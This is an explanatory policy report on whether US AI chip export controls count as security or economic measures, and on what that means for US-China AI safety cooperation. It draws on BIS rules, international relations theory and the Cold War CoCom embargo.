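# Are AI chip export controls security or economic measures, and what does the answer mean for AI safety cooperation between states?

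## Chip export controls, safety cooperation and the question of classification

Since October 2022 the United States has barred companies from sending its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China without a government licence. Rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad are called export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export controls. In November 2026 BIS extended the chip controls to remote access, meaning the use of chips in someone else's data centre over a network, usually by renting them.

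The US and Chinese governments described the new rule in very different terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it aims to ensure that sensitive technologies are not "exploited in ways that threaten U.S. national security" (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). On 17 November, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*, 2026).

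Whether the controls are security or economic measures matters for AI safety cooperation as well as trade. The same two governments have begun to talk about reducing the dangers of AI, and according to one tradition in international relations theory, states cooperate less readily on security than on commerce.

### What the chips do

An AI model is, in computing terms, a very long list of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies numbers that stand for the user's text by these weights and adds up the results, billions of times for each word. Training, the process that sets the weights, repeats this work over trillions of words and adjusts the weights a little after each batch. An AI chip such as the H100, from the American company Nvidia, does thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few.

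One chip is still far too slow to train a large model. The H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 320 years for a training run of 10^25 operations, the size above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Ten thousand of them could finish in twelve days at full speed, but in practice would take something like a month, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Running a finished model takes far less computation per answer, but a company with millions of users needs a great many chips for that too. Governments have reason to control chips because AI developers can't easily do without large numbers of them, and large numbers are fairly hard to hide.

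In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also gave a military reason for the controls. It argued that models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that China seeks the chips to surpass the American military.

### How an American control works

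The legal authority for the chip rules comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in August 2018 as part of a defence bill. It is in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code (2018), which covers war and national defence. The Act requires the president to control exports for a list of purposes, including keeping goods out of threatening military programmes and preserving the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States. Congress also put economic strength in the list, declaring that national security requires American leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing, and that such leadership requires American firms to be competitive in global markets. Officials must weigh a control's effect on the economy before they impose it. *The U.S. Export Control System* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021), a report for Congress, describes balancing security and export competitiveness as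 a difficulty that goes back several decades.

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods and gives each kind an entry number. The most powerful AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the use. An exporter that needs one applies to BIS, which decides together with other departments. The Act forbids any fee for the application.

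The policy depends mostly on the standard officials use to review these applications. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse, and under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve. In its 2023 rule, BIS set a presumption of denial for advanced chips bound for Macau or countries in Country Group D:5, and a presumption of approval for most other destinations that required a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes D:5 as the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The presumption of denial also depends on a company's ownership, so a firm in Singapore whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing gets the same treatment as its parent.

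In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved one class of chips to case-by-case review, which falls between the two presumptions. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows such review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and of comparable or weaker chips. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, since companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal. The buyer must screen its customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay orders from customers in the United States, and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. BIS defended these supply conditions on security grounds, as a way to keep China's computing capacity from overtaking America's, but they also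 benefit American buyers.

The controls cover goods that never enter the United States. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, using American software and machinery. Under its foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over foreign-made goods that result from such American technology. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a case in which BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries to its list of restricted companies. From then on, a chip factory anywhere needed a BIS licence to send them the chips it had made for them. Guo's phrase "long-arm jurisdiction" refers to this kind of authority.

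### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips the rules cover, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP). An annex to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a proclamation that put a tariff on some of the same chips, sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, where one step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers count each step as two operations. Data sheet figures already include this doubling, so the score is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. For a chip that works at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

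For the H100, the formula gives 989 × 16 = 15,824, or roughly 16,000. At 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the result is nearly the same. Nvidia also advertises a figure about twice as high for sparse calculations, in which the chip can skip many zeros, but the formula excludes it.

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to stay below the American limits of the time. The chip performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 148 by 16 gives its score of 2,368, about 15 per cent of the H100's. In 2023 BIS set one of its main thresholds at 4,800, which is about twice the H20's score and less than a third of the H100's.

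The same unit also works for whole data centres. The November 2026 rule covers those that offer Chinese and other D:5 companies more than 12 million TPP. Dividing that by 16,000 gives 750 chips, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to the news site TechCrunch.

TPP measures only arithmetic, which is a weakness because a chip running a model to answer users' questions must also repeatedly fetch the model's weights from memory. The H20 does this slightly faster than the H100, so it is better for such work than its TPP suggests. The January 2026 rule therefore sets ceilings on both TPP (21,000) and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second).

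### Four levels of safety cooperation

AI safety cooperation here means joint or coordinated action by states to reduce dangers from AI systems. It covers activities that require very different things of governments, so a dispute over chips need not affect them all in the same way.

The least demanding form of cooperation is an exchange of practices, in which officials or scientists tell one another how they test and supervise AI systems. This requires little trust, since each side chooses what to share. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members founded in November 2024, carried out such exchanges among governments that were mostly already friendly; China was not a founder.

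Incident notification requires more of states, because each must quickly report its own failures to others who may use the news against it. The obvious model is the convention that states adopted after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which obliges each of them to notify the others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross a border.

Joint testing gives foreign officials direct access to AI systems. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The two countries were close allies, and Anthropic had consented. Between rivals, the same exercise could expose what a model can do and how its developer protects it, information that intelligence services try to collect.

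Mutual limits are promises by each side not to do something it could do. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement of intent with no inspections or penalties, and it didn't require either side to give up anything it was known to want. A limit on how large a model either country may train would require both to give up much more, and each would need some way to count the other's chips.

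### Five tests for a measure

The labels "security" and "economic" are too broad on their own to sort actual rules, so we grouped the five tests below for this report. No government or court uses them as a set. A measure passes a test when the answer supports classifying it as a security measure.

| Test | Question | Answer pointing to security | Answer pointing to economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | What do officials say the measure is for? | Keeping a capability from a foreign military | Protecting a commercial lead |
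| Legal basis | Which law gives them the power? | A law on defence or national security | A law on trade or competition |
| Fit to military use | How well do the listed goods match what armed forces need? | Closely | Loosely, with much civilian trade caught |
| Bargaining | Will the government give the measure up for something unrelated to the danger? | No | Yes, for purchases, tariffs or minerals |
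| Who is denied | Which buyers lose access? | Armed forces and their suppliers | A rival's whole industry |

These questions can have different answers for the same measure. Suppose a country makes a processor used in both submarine sonar and the fish-finders on trawlers. Its defence ministry cites the submarines and bans exports of the processor to a rival under a national security law. The ban counts as a security measure by its stated purpose and legal basis. It does only moderately well on fit, because most of the processors go into fish-finders, and badly on who is denied access, because the ban affects the rival's fishing fleet as well as its navy. Six months later, the government lifts the ban in exchange for lower duties on its beef. The ban fails on bargaining, because the government traded it away while the submarines were as dangerous as before, although the original fear may have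 been sincere.

The number of tests a measure passes does not show how far it is a security measure, partly because some tests are weaker evidence than others. Stated purpose is the easiest test to pass, since an official can always mention security, and officials often mention security and economic aims together. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praising the November rule because it keeps chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and because it protects "America's lead in the AI race". Authorship is no better a guide. According to BIS, the Treasury (a finance ministry) and the National Security Council (the president's security staff) wrote that rule. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took the unusual wording as a sign that agencies had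 disagreed over whether to issue it.

The legal basis of a measure can mislead in the same way. The January 2026 tariff on chips is clearly an economic instrument, but the president imposed it under a law on threats to national security, which tells officials to take the nation's economic welfare into account. Bargaining and denial are harder to fake because they concern what a government does. Even so, a government may relax a control because the chips have become ordinary, and from outside that can look like a concession.

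### Why the label does not settle the merits

Calling a control a security measure describes its aim. Whether the control is justified depends on how real the danger is, whether the control reduces it, how much it harms bystanders, and whether the law allows it. Sincere fear may motivate a ban that achieves nothing. Congress acknowledged this in the 2018 Act, where it noted that controls by one country alone generally work less well when foreign suppliers offer the same goods. An economic aim does not make a measure wrong either. World trade rules let a government put duties on imports that another state has unfairly subsidised, and these duties need no security justification.

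The word "coercion" blurs the two questions because it both classifies and condemns. In its narrower sense, coercion means imposing or threatening harm to make someone do something. Keeping a good from a rival so that the rival will not have it is denial, which may be harsher but involves no demand. Guo named no demand on 17 November, and the injuries he listed, to China's high-tech industry, its companies and global supply chains, are what denial would produce. The charge of coercion in the narrow sense requires evidence that Washington offered to relax controls in return for something, and the trade negotiations of 2025 and 2026 are the place to look for it.

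Beijing does not separate security from economic interests either. On the day that Guo spoke, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of having "generalized the concept of national security". The ministry also threatened countermeasures to defend China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Accepting that description of the countermeasures does not settle whether they would be proportionate, and the same is true of the American rule.

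## High politics and low politics: why the classification might matter

Scholars of international relations have long divided government affairs into high politics, the matters a state considers vital to its survival, and low politics, the economic, social and technical matters that are not. Many expect states to agree more easily on low politics. If they are right, it matters whether the US and Chinese governments see AI chips as more like weapons or more like ordinary goods, because each will bring that view to talks on AI safety. But much of the debate over the distinction is about how much a state could lose from a deal and how well it can monitor its partner, and neither depends strictly on the deal's subject.

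### Hoffmann's distinction and the attack on it

The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann gave the distinction its best-known form in *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966), an essay on Western Europe. In the 1950s six countries had begun to merge their markets, and Ernst Haas and his school expected the process to spread by itself. Common tariffs would create a need for a common farm policy, and so on, until national governments had little left to decide alone. In 1965 President Charles de Gaulle broke the pattern by keeping French ministers away from the European Community's meetings in a dispute over its powers. Hoffmann argued that Haas's school had wrongly generalized from economic bargains to all bargains.

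Hoffmann argued that a government can accept a loss on wheat if it gains on cars, but that no gain elsewhere, least of all on a lesser matter, makes up for a loss on a vital issue. Governments therefore accept vague and open-ended commitments when the worst outcome is a bad year for farmers, and refuse them when it is losing control of the army or of foreign policy. He compared sovereignty to an artichoke, whose heart remains after the leaves are eaten, and thought governments would grow more watchful as the leaves came off.

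Hoffmann also wrote that when states disagree about vital interests, the disagreement can spread even to their patient work on welfare. AI safety cooperation is exposed to this risk, because an exchange of testing methods may threaten nobody and still take place between governments that quarrel over much else. He thought that small states deal with a higher proportion of welfare issues and gain most from joint institutions, while big powers have more at stake in high politics and find such institutions less satisfying.

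Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued against the idea that issues have a fixed ranking. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977) they described a condition called complex interdependence, in which states deal with one another through many channels, including companies and individual ministries, and do not use force against one another. No issue permanently outranks the rest. Oil or exchange rates may top the agenda one year and fishing rights another, depending on who pushes for them, and a large army is of little help in settling any of them. Keohane and Nye offered this as an ideal type. US relations with Canada came fairly close to it, but they did not claim that US relations with the Soviet Union did. The United States and China fit neither case well, because they trade heavily and have many channels of contact while their armed forces also prepare to fight each other.

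### Unreturned cooperation

No world government enforces trade or arms treaties, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Yet by the early 1980s states had built extensive rules for trade and had reached only a handful of serious agreements on arms. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, pointed out that anarchy cannot explain this difference by itself, because it is present in both fields.

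Charles Lipson looked instead at what happens to a government that cooperates and gets nothing in return. A government that cuts a tariff while its partner cheats loses some sales and can put the tariff back. Giving up a class of weapons that a rival secretly keeps may do immediate and grave harm, and there may be no later chance to correct the mistake. Poor monitoring makes this worse because the state learns of the betrayal late. Lipson's example was SALT II, the 1979 treaty to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, which the US Senate never approved. The treaty's opponents stressed how hard it would be to check Soviet compliance. Lipson traced the difficulty to the weapons themselves, the wording of the treaty and the limits of remote surveillance without inspectors on site.

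The contrast is one of degree, and it does not follow the labels exactly. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) noted that military budgets resemble trade, because each side can answer this year's increase next year. A currency devaluation under the old gold-based system looked more like a surprise attack, because it could suddenly wipe out part of another country's reserves. Lipson himself listed the American decision of August 1971 to stop exchanging dollars for gold as a notable exception among economic affairs. Economic cheating can also be hard to see, since a government can pass off an export subsidy as domestic policy. The word "security" is therefore a rough guide to how much a betrayed state loses and how soon it finds out, both of which can be examined directly.

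### When the security dilemma eases

Lipson built on the security dilemma, the problem that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why states cooperate as often as they do despite this problem.

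Part of his answer concerns how much a state loses when it is cheated. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does, while one that a single blow could destroy must react to the first ambiguous sign of cheating. Robert Jervis described the best arrangement as one in which a state would not suffer greatly if the other cheated, but both would lose heavily in the long run if cooperation collapsed. Lipson thought such arrangements more common in economic affairs. Governments can also create them by using inspections, which give early warning, and by splitting one large exchange into many small ones, which limits the loss from any single betrayal.

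The other part concerns weapons. Jervis asked whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether an observer can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. If attack has the advantage and the postures look alike, even a peaceful state has reason to arm and strike first. Jervis called this situation "doubly dangerous" and thought Europe before 1914 came near it. If defence has the advantage and the postures differ, states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. In the two remaining cases, a defensive advantage can keep rivals fairly safe even when they cannot read each other's intentions, and visible differences between postures at least give warning of an aggressor when attack has the advantage.

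Jervis's most careful example was submarine-launched missiles. In the 1970s they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they are unsuited to hunting other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. Equipment for finding submarines did threaten that ability, and a state that wanted to reassure its rival could stop developing it. Jervis admitted two complications. A navy has to study submarine hunting to know whether its own submarines are safe, and it needs to hunt the submarines that attack ships.

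AI chips have no such division, since the same processors can train models that find software flaws for defenders to repair or for attackers to use. By Jervis's distinction, this puts them among the harder cases, though how far AI favours attack over defence is an open question. Reassurance carries risks even when offensive and defensive postures can be told apart. Montgomery (2006) argued in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that a state can safely reveal peaceful motives only when the two postures differ and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. He found that a strong defensive advantage makes reassurance difficult, because every state then adopts defensive forces, whatever its motives, and only a large concession will distinguish the peaceful ones.

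Jervis also warned that a government that believes its own measures threaten only aggressors will take any protest as proof of guilt. In 1949, for example, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty that founded NATO. An American official who describes chip controls as purely protective could hold the same belief, as could a Chinese official who describes countermeasures that way.

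### A worked example

The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model from game theory, shows how much Lipson's two factors can affect cooperation. In each round, two states choose whether to cooperate or defect (cheat). From best to worst, the outcomes for each state are cheating a cooperating partner (the temptation payoff), mutual cooperation (the reward), mutual cheating (the punishment), and cooperating with a cheat (the sucker's payoff). The numbers below are illustrative; nobody has measured them for any real negotiation.

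| Payoff per round | Trade issue | Security issue |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation | 4 | 10 |
| Reward | 3 | 3 |
| Punishment | 1 | 1 |
| Sucker | 0 | −20 |

The game continues indefinitely, and each state values a payoff in the next round at 0.9 of the same payoff now. One point in every round from now on is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and one point in every round starting with the next is worth 9.

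A state does not know which kind of partner it faces. With probability *q*, the partner is a conditional cooperator, which cooperates until the other side cheats and then never cooperates again. Otherwise, the partner is a constant defector. The state can cooperate until its partner cheats, or it can defect throughout.

Take the trade issue. Against a conditional cooperator, cooperation earns 3 × 10 = 30. Defection earns 4 once and then 1 in every later round, or 4 + 9 = 13. Cooperation is better by 17. Against a constant defector, cooperation earns 0 once and then 1 in every later round, or 9, while defection earns 10. Here cooperation is worse by 1. It is worthwhile on average if

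17*q* ≥ 1 × (1 − *q*), so *q* ≥ 1/18, or about 0.06.

On the security issue, cooperation with a conditional cooperator still earns 30, but defection now earns 10 + 9 = 19, which cuts the advantage to 11. Against a constant defector, cooperation earns −20 + 9 = −11 and defection earns 10, a difference of 21. The condition becomes

11*q* ≥ 21 × (1 − *q*), so *q* ≥ 21/32, or about 0.66.

A government would sign the trade deal even with a partner it thought almost certainly dishonest, but it would sign the security deal only if it thought the partner at least about two-thirds likely to be honest. Most of the difference comes from the sucker's payoff, which a government receives when it cooperates and its partner cheats. Changing only that payoff in the trade game, from 0 to −20, raises the required probability of honesty to 0.55. Changing only the temptation, from 4 to 10, raises it to 0.08;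 the temptation is the payoff for cheating a partner who cooperates. Jervis likewise thought fear of exploitation was the strongest force behind the security dilemma.

Other changes to the game move the thresholds as follows.

| Version of the game | Trade: lowest *q* | Security: lowest *q* |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| The next round counts 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Each side notices cheating one round later | 0.12 | 0.93 |
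| A trial round at one-tenth of the stakes comes first | under 0.01 | 0.11 |

The row on late detection is based on Lipson's point about monitoring. If detection is delayed by a single round, the trade deal remains easy but the security deal becomes nearly impossible. The row on discounting reflects Oye's observation that leaders in their final term are likely to care less about later payoffs than leaders who hope for re-election.

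The trial round applies Jervis's advice about small steps and helps enormously, but partly because the cheats in the model are naive. A real cheat could behave well while the stakes were low and cheat once they rose. The honest partner in the model is also unforgiving. If that partner forgave a lapse after one round, it could make sense for a state to cheat first on trade, find out what kind of partner it had and then make amends. The trade threshold would then rise to about 0.37, while the security threshold would stay at 0.66.

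A change in the order of preferences would do more damage than any of these. If one government prefers a race to mutual limits, no value of *q* brings agreement, a situation game theorists call Deadlock. Oye advised scholars who see two states in conflict to consider Deadlock before asking what kept them from realising a common interest. The absence of a treaty on how large a model each country may train could simply mean that one of them does not want it.

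### When the partner gains more

The discussion so far has assumed that each state cares only about its own gains. Realism, the school of thought that puts the struggle for power and survival at the centre of world politics, holds that states also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with their partners. A partner that grows faster from a deal may be a more dangerous enemy later.

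Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, made this the realist answer to the more hopeful work of Lipson and others. He proposed that a state values a deal as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is its partner's and *k* measures how much the gap between them bothers it. Joseph Grieco assumed that *k* is above zero even between allies and larger between states that fear each other.

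Suppose a deal brings one state 25 and its partner 60, and *k* measures how much the first state minds its partner gaining more. With *k* at 0.8, the deal is worth 25 − 0.8 × 35 = −3 to the first state, which refuses a profit because its partner's is bigger. Lieshout (1992) uses the same payoffs in *Neo-institutional realism* but sets *k* at 0.7, which makes the deal worth +0.5, enough to accept. The state refuses once *k* passes 25/35, or about 0.71, so a modest rise in suspicion can make it turn down a deal whose terms have not changed.

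Lieshout was criticising the formula. Grieco's verbal rule was that a state will refuse a deal from which its partner gains more, so the state should have refused at 0.7 as well. Lieshout's more important objection was that Grieco had left out the status quo. A state threatened with destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance that benefits its ally far more, because the alternative is worse. This matters particularly for safety agreements, whose purpose is to avert harm to both sides. If the state in the example expected to lose 10 from a shared accident, a deal worth −3 would be better.

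Other critics asked when relative gains matter. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that they impede cooperation between two states but matter much less as the number of competitors grows. A rough calculation, far simpler than his model, illustrates the result. Suppose the first state has nine equal rivals and compares its gain with their average. Only one of them signs the deal and gains 60, so the average gain among the nine is 6.7. With *k* still at 0.8, the deal is now worth 25 + 0.8 × 18.3, or about 40, because the state falls behind its partner but pulls ahead of the other eight.

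*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) attributes states' concern about relative gains to their circumstances, whereas Grieco had treated it as part of what states want. In Powell's model, a state that gains more now can use the advantage to attack later. When the losses from fighting are small enough to make war a real option, this prospect blocks deals that would otherwise benefit both states. When the losses are too large, the gap in gains stops mattering and the states can cooperate, although their basic aims are the same in both situations.

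In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco argued that Duncan Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case and that Powell's model, though useful, left out other reasons for states to watch a rival's gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that concern over relative gains weakens as the number of states grows.

Between the United States and China, one of these conditions hinders cooperation and the other helps it. At the leading edge of AI, the two countries are close to Snidal's two-state case, in which relative gains matter most. But both have nuclear weapons, which would make a major war disastrous. By Powell's reasoning, that should leave room for deals that benefit one side more than the other. There is less room if officials expect AI itself to make force less dangerous to use, for example through cyberattacks that stop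 short of war.

### Trade that arms a rival

In *Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade* (1989), Joanne Gowa brought the concern for power into the study of ordinary commerce. She argued that trade makes both countries richer and so frees resources that either can spend on its armed forces. This is a benefit between allies but a danger between adversaries, and the companies doing the trading have no reason to take that danger into account. Economists call an effect that the buyer and seller ignore an externality, so this one is a security externality.

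Suppose a company earns a $20 million profit by selling a rival country a processor used in both sonar and fish-finders. The rival's submarines become harder to find, and the company's own government must spend $30 million on better detectors. The sale leaves the country $10 million worse off overall, so a government that bans it is correcting a market failure, much as it would by taxing a polluting factory. If the better detectors cost only $5 million, the ban would cost the country more than it saved.

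Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested the broader claim in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), using data on trade among major powers for the eighty years from 1905. Countries in the same alliance traded substantially more with each other, and the effect was stronger when the world was divided into two blocs than when it had several great powers. Gowa's explanation was that alliances are harder to leave in a two-bloc world, so a country can be more confident that an ally it enriches through trade will remain an ally. The evidence shows that political alignment and trade go together, but not how large the security cost of any one product is.

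On this view, security and economics overlap. All trade with an adversary does some harm to security, because the adversary gets richer even by exporting beef, and selling it chips does further harm if it can put them to military use. The size of that harm has to be weighed against the gain from trade. Broad security claims also deserve suspicion, because a government that accepted Gowa's argument in its most general form could call any restriction on a rival's trade a security measure, and the rival could reply that the word "security" had become meaningless.

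### Security as a successful claim

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde asked how an issue comes to count as a security issue, setting aside which dangers are real. They argued that this happens when someone presents it as a security issue and others accept the claim, a process they called securitisation.

In securitisation, a person with some authority, such as a minister, declares that something of great value faces a threat to its existence, claims that ordinary procedures are too slow or too weak, and asks for exceptional measures. An audience then has to accept the claim, or at least tolerate the measures. For example, a minister who warns that foreign fish-finders threaten the nation has made only a securitising move if parliament ignores the warning. The fish-finder becomes a security issue if parliament passes an emergency ban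 without the usual debate, whether or not any submarine ever used its processor.

The three authors thought this was harder to do with economic matters in a market economy. Competition depends on companies fearing failure, so a threat to a company or an industry does not usually count as a threat to the nation's existence. An official who wants to protect an industry therefore does better to tie it to something whose survival plainly matters, such as the armed forces. This is a reason to look for such a link in the justification for any chip control, and to check whether it holds.

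A fair objection is that the theory leaves out whether the danger is real. Accurate and cynical warnings go through the same steps, so the theory alone can't be used to distinguish them. Analysts still have to ask separately how well a measure fits military use. The theory is better at explaining what happens after an audience accepts a security claim. A leader who then gives up the measure for soybean purchases appears to have sold the nation's safety. Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where governments can bargain over them.

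The audience that matters for the classification is usually domestic. An American official needs Congress, but not Beijing, to accept that advanced chips are a security matter. When China's commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, it was contesting the label before other audiences, including Chinese companies and third countries. The same control can therefore be firmly established as high politics in Washington and regarded as commercial aggression in Beijing, and the two governments then enter talks on AI safety from those positions.

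### Two rival predictions

These theories support two opposite expectations about what a security label on chip controls does to AI safety cooperation.

One prediction, which may be called the distrust prediction, is that safety cooperation should shrink as controls tighten and officials describe them in more serious terms. When a government classes chips as vital to survival, it stands to lose more from being cheated in any agreement that touches them, as in the security column of the worked game. The other government sees a rival trying to keep it weak, and thinks it less likely that the rival is a conditional cooperator. Both care more about relative gains, and both classify more information, which makes monitoring harder. Joint testing and mutual limits would suffer first, while an exchange of testing practices might survive because it resembles the trial round at a tenth of the stakes.

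The other is the separation prediction, which starts from issue linkage, the practice of making agreement on one matter depend on concessions on another. Suppose a safety agreement is worth 3 to China and relief from chip controls is worth 10. If Beijing signs the safety agreement now, it gets 3. If it holds out for both, it gets 13 when Washington gives in and nothing when Washington refuses. Holding out is the better choice whenever the chance of success is above 3/13, or about 0.23. If Washington will plainly never trade away a control, that chance falls towards zero and signing becomes the better choice. Washington can make the same calculation and hold back safety cooperation to win concessions on minerals or purchases.

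Two of Lipson's observations support the separation prediction. Following Oye, he described blackmail as a threat to do something one does not want to do for its own sake, in the hope that the other side will make concessions to prevent it. A control that a government wants for its own sake cannot work as blackmail, however much it hurts the other side. He also noted that separate bureaucracies tend to handle separate issues, which strengthens cooperation within each issue over time and weakens the connections between them. If one set of officials licenses chips and another discusses AI accidents, each can continue its work as long as their leaders do not link the two issues.

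Distinguishing between the predictions requires evidence about timing and about how governments behave. The distrust prediction gains support if safety talks stop after a new control and the government that leaves cites the control as its reason. The separation prediction gains support if talks continue under firm controls but stall when leaders start offering chips as part of a trade deal. A correlation between tighter controls and fewer talks is not enough, because a general worsening of relations could cause both.

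The two mechanisms can also do harm together. If a government declares a chip vital to national security and later offers it for sale in a trade negotiation, the declaration raises the stakes and the suspicion, and the other side learns from the offer that it can gain by holding out.

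## The Cold War technology embargo and arms control

For more than forty years the United States and its allies refused to sell the Soviet bloc their best computers, machine tools and electronics. During those decades Washington and Moscow also signed treaties limiting their nuclear weapons. The distrust prediction implies that the embargo should have hindered those treaties, while the separation prediction implies that it need not have, as long as nobody offered to trade it away. The Cold War record fits the separation prediction better, although the Soviet Union was a very different target from China.

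### How CoCom worked

The allies ran the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in January 1950 and closed in 1994. It grew from seven members to fifteen by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. No treaty bound them, and probably no written agreement did either. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment attributed their early cooperation to American aid. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was about $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. The Battle Act of 1951 let Washington cut off aid to any country that sold restricted goods to the Soviet bloc, but it never did so.

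CoCom kept three lists. Two covered munitions and nuclear materials and caused little argument. The third covered dual-use industrial goods, which had both civilian and military uses, and was divided into International Lists I, II and III. Members agreed not to sell List I goods without special permission. They could sell List II goods up to a fixed quantity, and List III goods freely, provided that they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

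A government that wanted to sell a List I computer to the Soviet Union took its request to CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block a sale. In practice the United States did nearly all the blocking, and it objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom turned down in 1977. Members submitted 1,087 requests that year and won approval for most of them. The United States had itself requested about half the exceptions that CoCom approved in the early 1970s, largely because American firms led the world in computers.

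A government that lost the vote could still declare the sale a matter of national interest and go ahead. A State Department official counted about a dozen such cases in thirty years. More often, a government kept an awkward sale from the committee altogether.

### Economic warfare or strategic embargo

CoCom's members never fully agreed on what the embargo was for. One possible aim was economic warfare, meaning weakening the whole Soviet economy because it paid for the army. The other was a strategic embargo limited to goods of military use. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, argued that "economic sanctions" is the wrong name for either, because the members intended the embargo to keep the Soviet Union weaker than it would otherwise have been, not to change its leaders' conduct. That makes the embargo a case of denial, in the sense used earlier, rather than coercion.

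Tor Egil Førland also showed why the two aims are hard to keep apart. Analysts who start from the theory of comparative advantage call a good strategic if a country makes it inefficiently and needs it for its strategy. Suppose a Soviet factory needs 100 days of labour to build a machine tool, but the country can import one in exchange for oil that takes 30 days of labour to produce. Each import frees 70 days of labour, which planners can move to a tank factory even if the imported tool makes only tractors. The same reasoning applies to most imports. Førland noted that in both world wars, attempts to stop only the goods that mattered for war ended in embargoes on almost everything. He also required a strategic good to contribute to military potential, but he allowed the contribution to be indirect, so the definition remains broad.

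American officials at first wanted economic warfare, and they won allied support for it. Mastanduno (1988), in *Trade as a strategic weapon*, linked the change in European attitudes to the Korean War, which made a Soviet attack in Europe seem more likely. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 270 two years later. Some Commerce and Defense officials were ready to coerce reluctant allies, but the State Department opposed this and prevailed.

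As the fear of war receded, Britain pressed for shorter lists, and in August 1954 CoCom made the largest cut in its history.

| CoCom industrial list | Items before | Items after |
|---|---|---|
| List I (no sale without an exception) | 270 | 167 |
| List II (limited quantities) | 80 | 23 |
| List III (sale with surveillance) | 124 | 62 |
| Total | 474 | 252 |

These figures are Michael Mastanduno's; the Office of Technology Assessment gives slightly different ones for the embargo list. In return for the shorter lists, the allies tacitly agreed to enforce them more strictly. The cut let Europeans sell a good deal of ordinary industrial equipment and shifted CoCom's purpose from economic warfare towards a strategic embargo. The United States shortened its own list to roughly match, but by the 1970s it again had the longest national list of any member.

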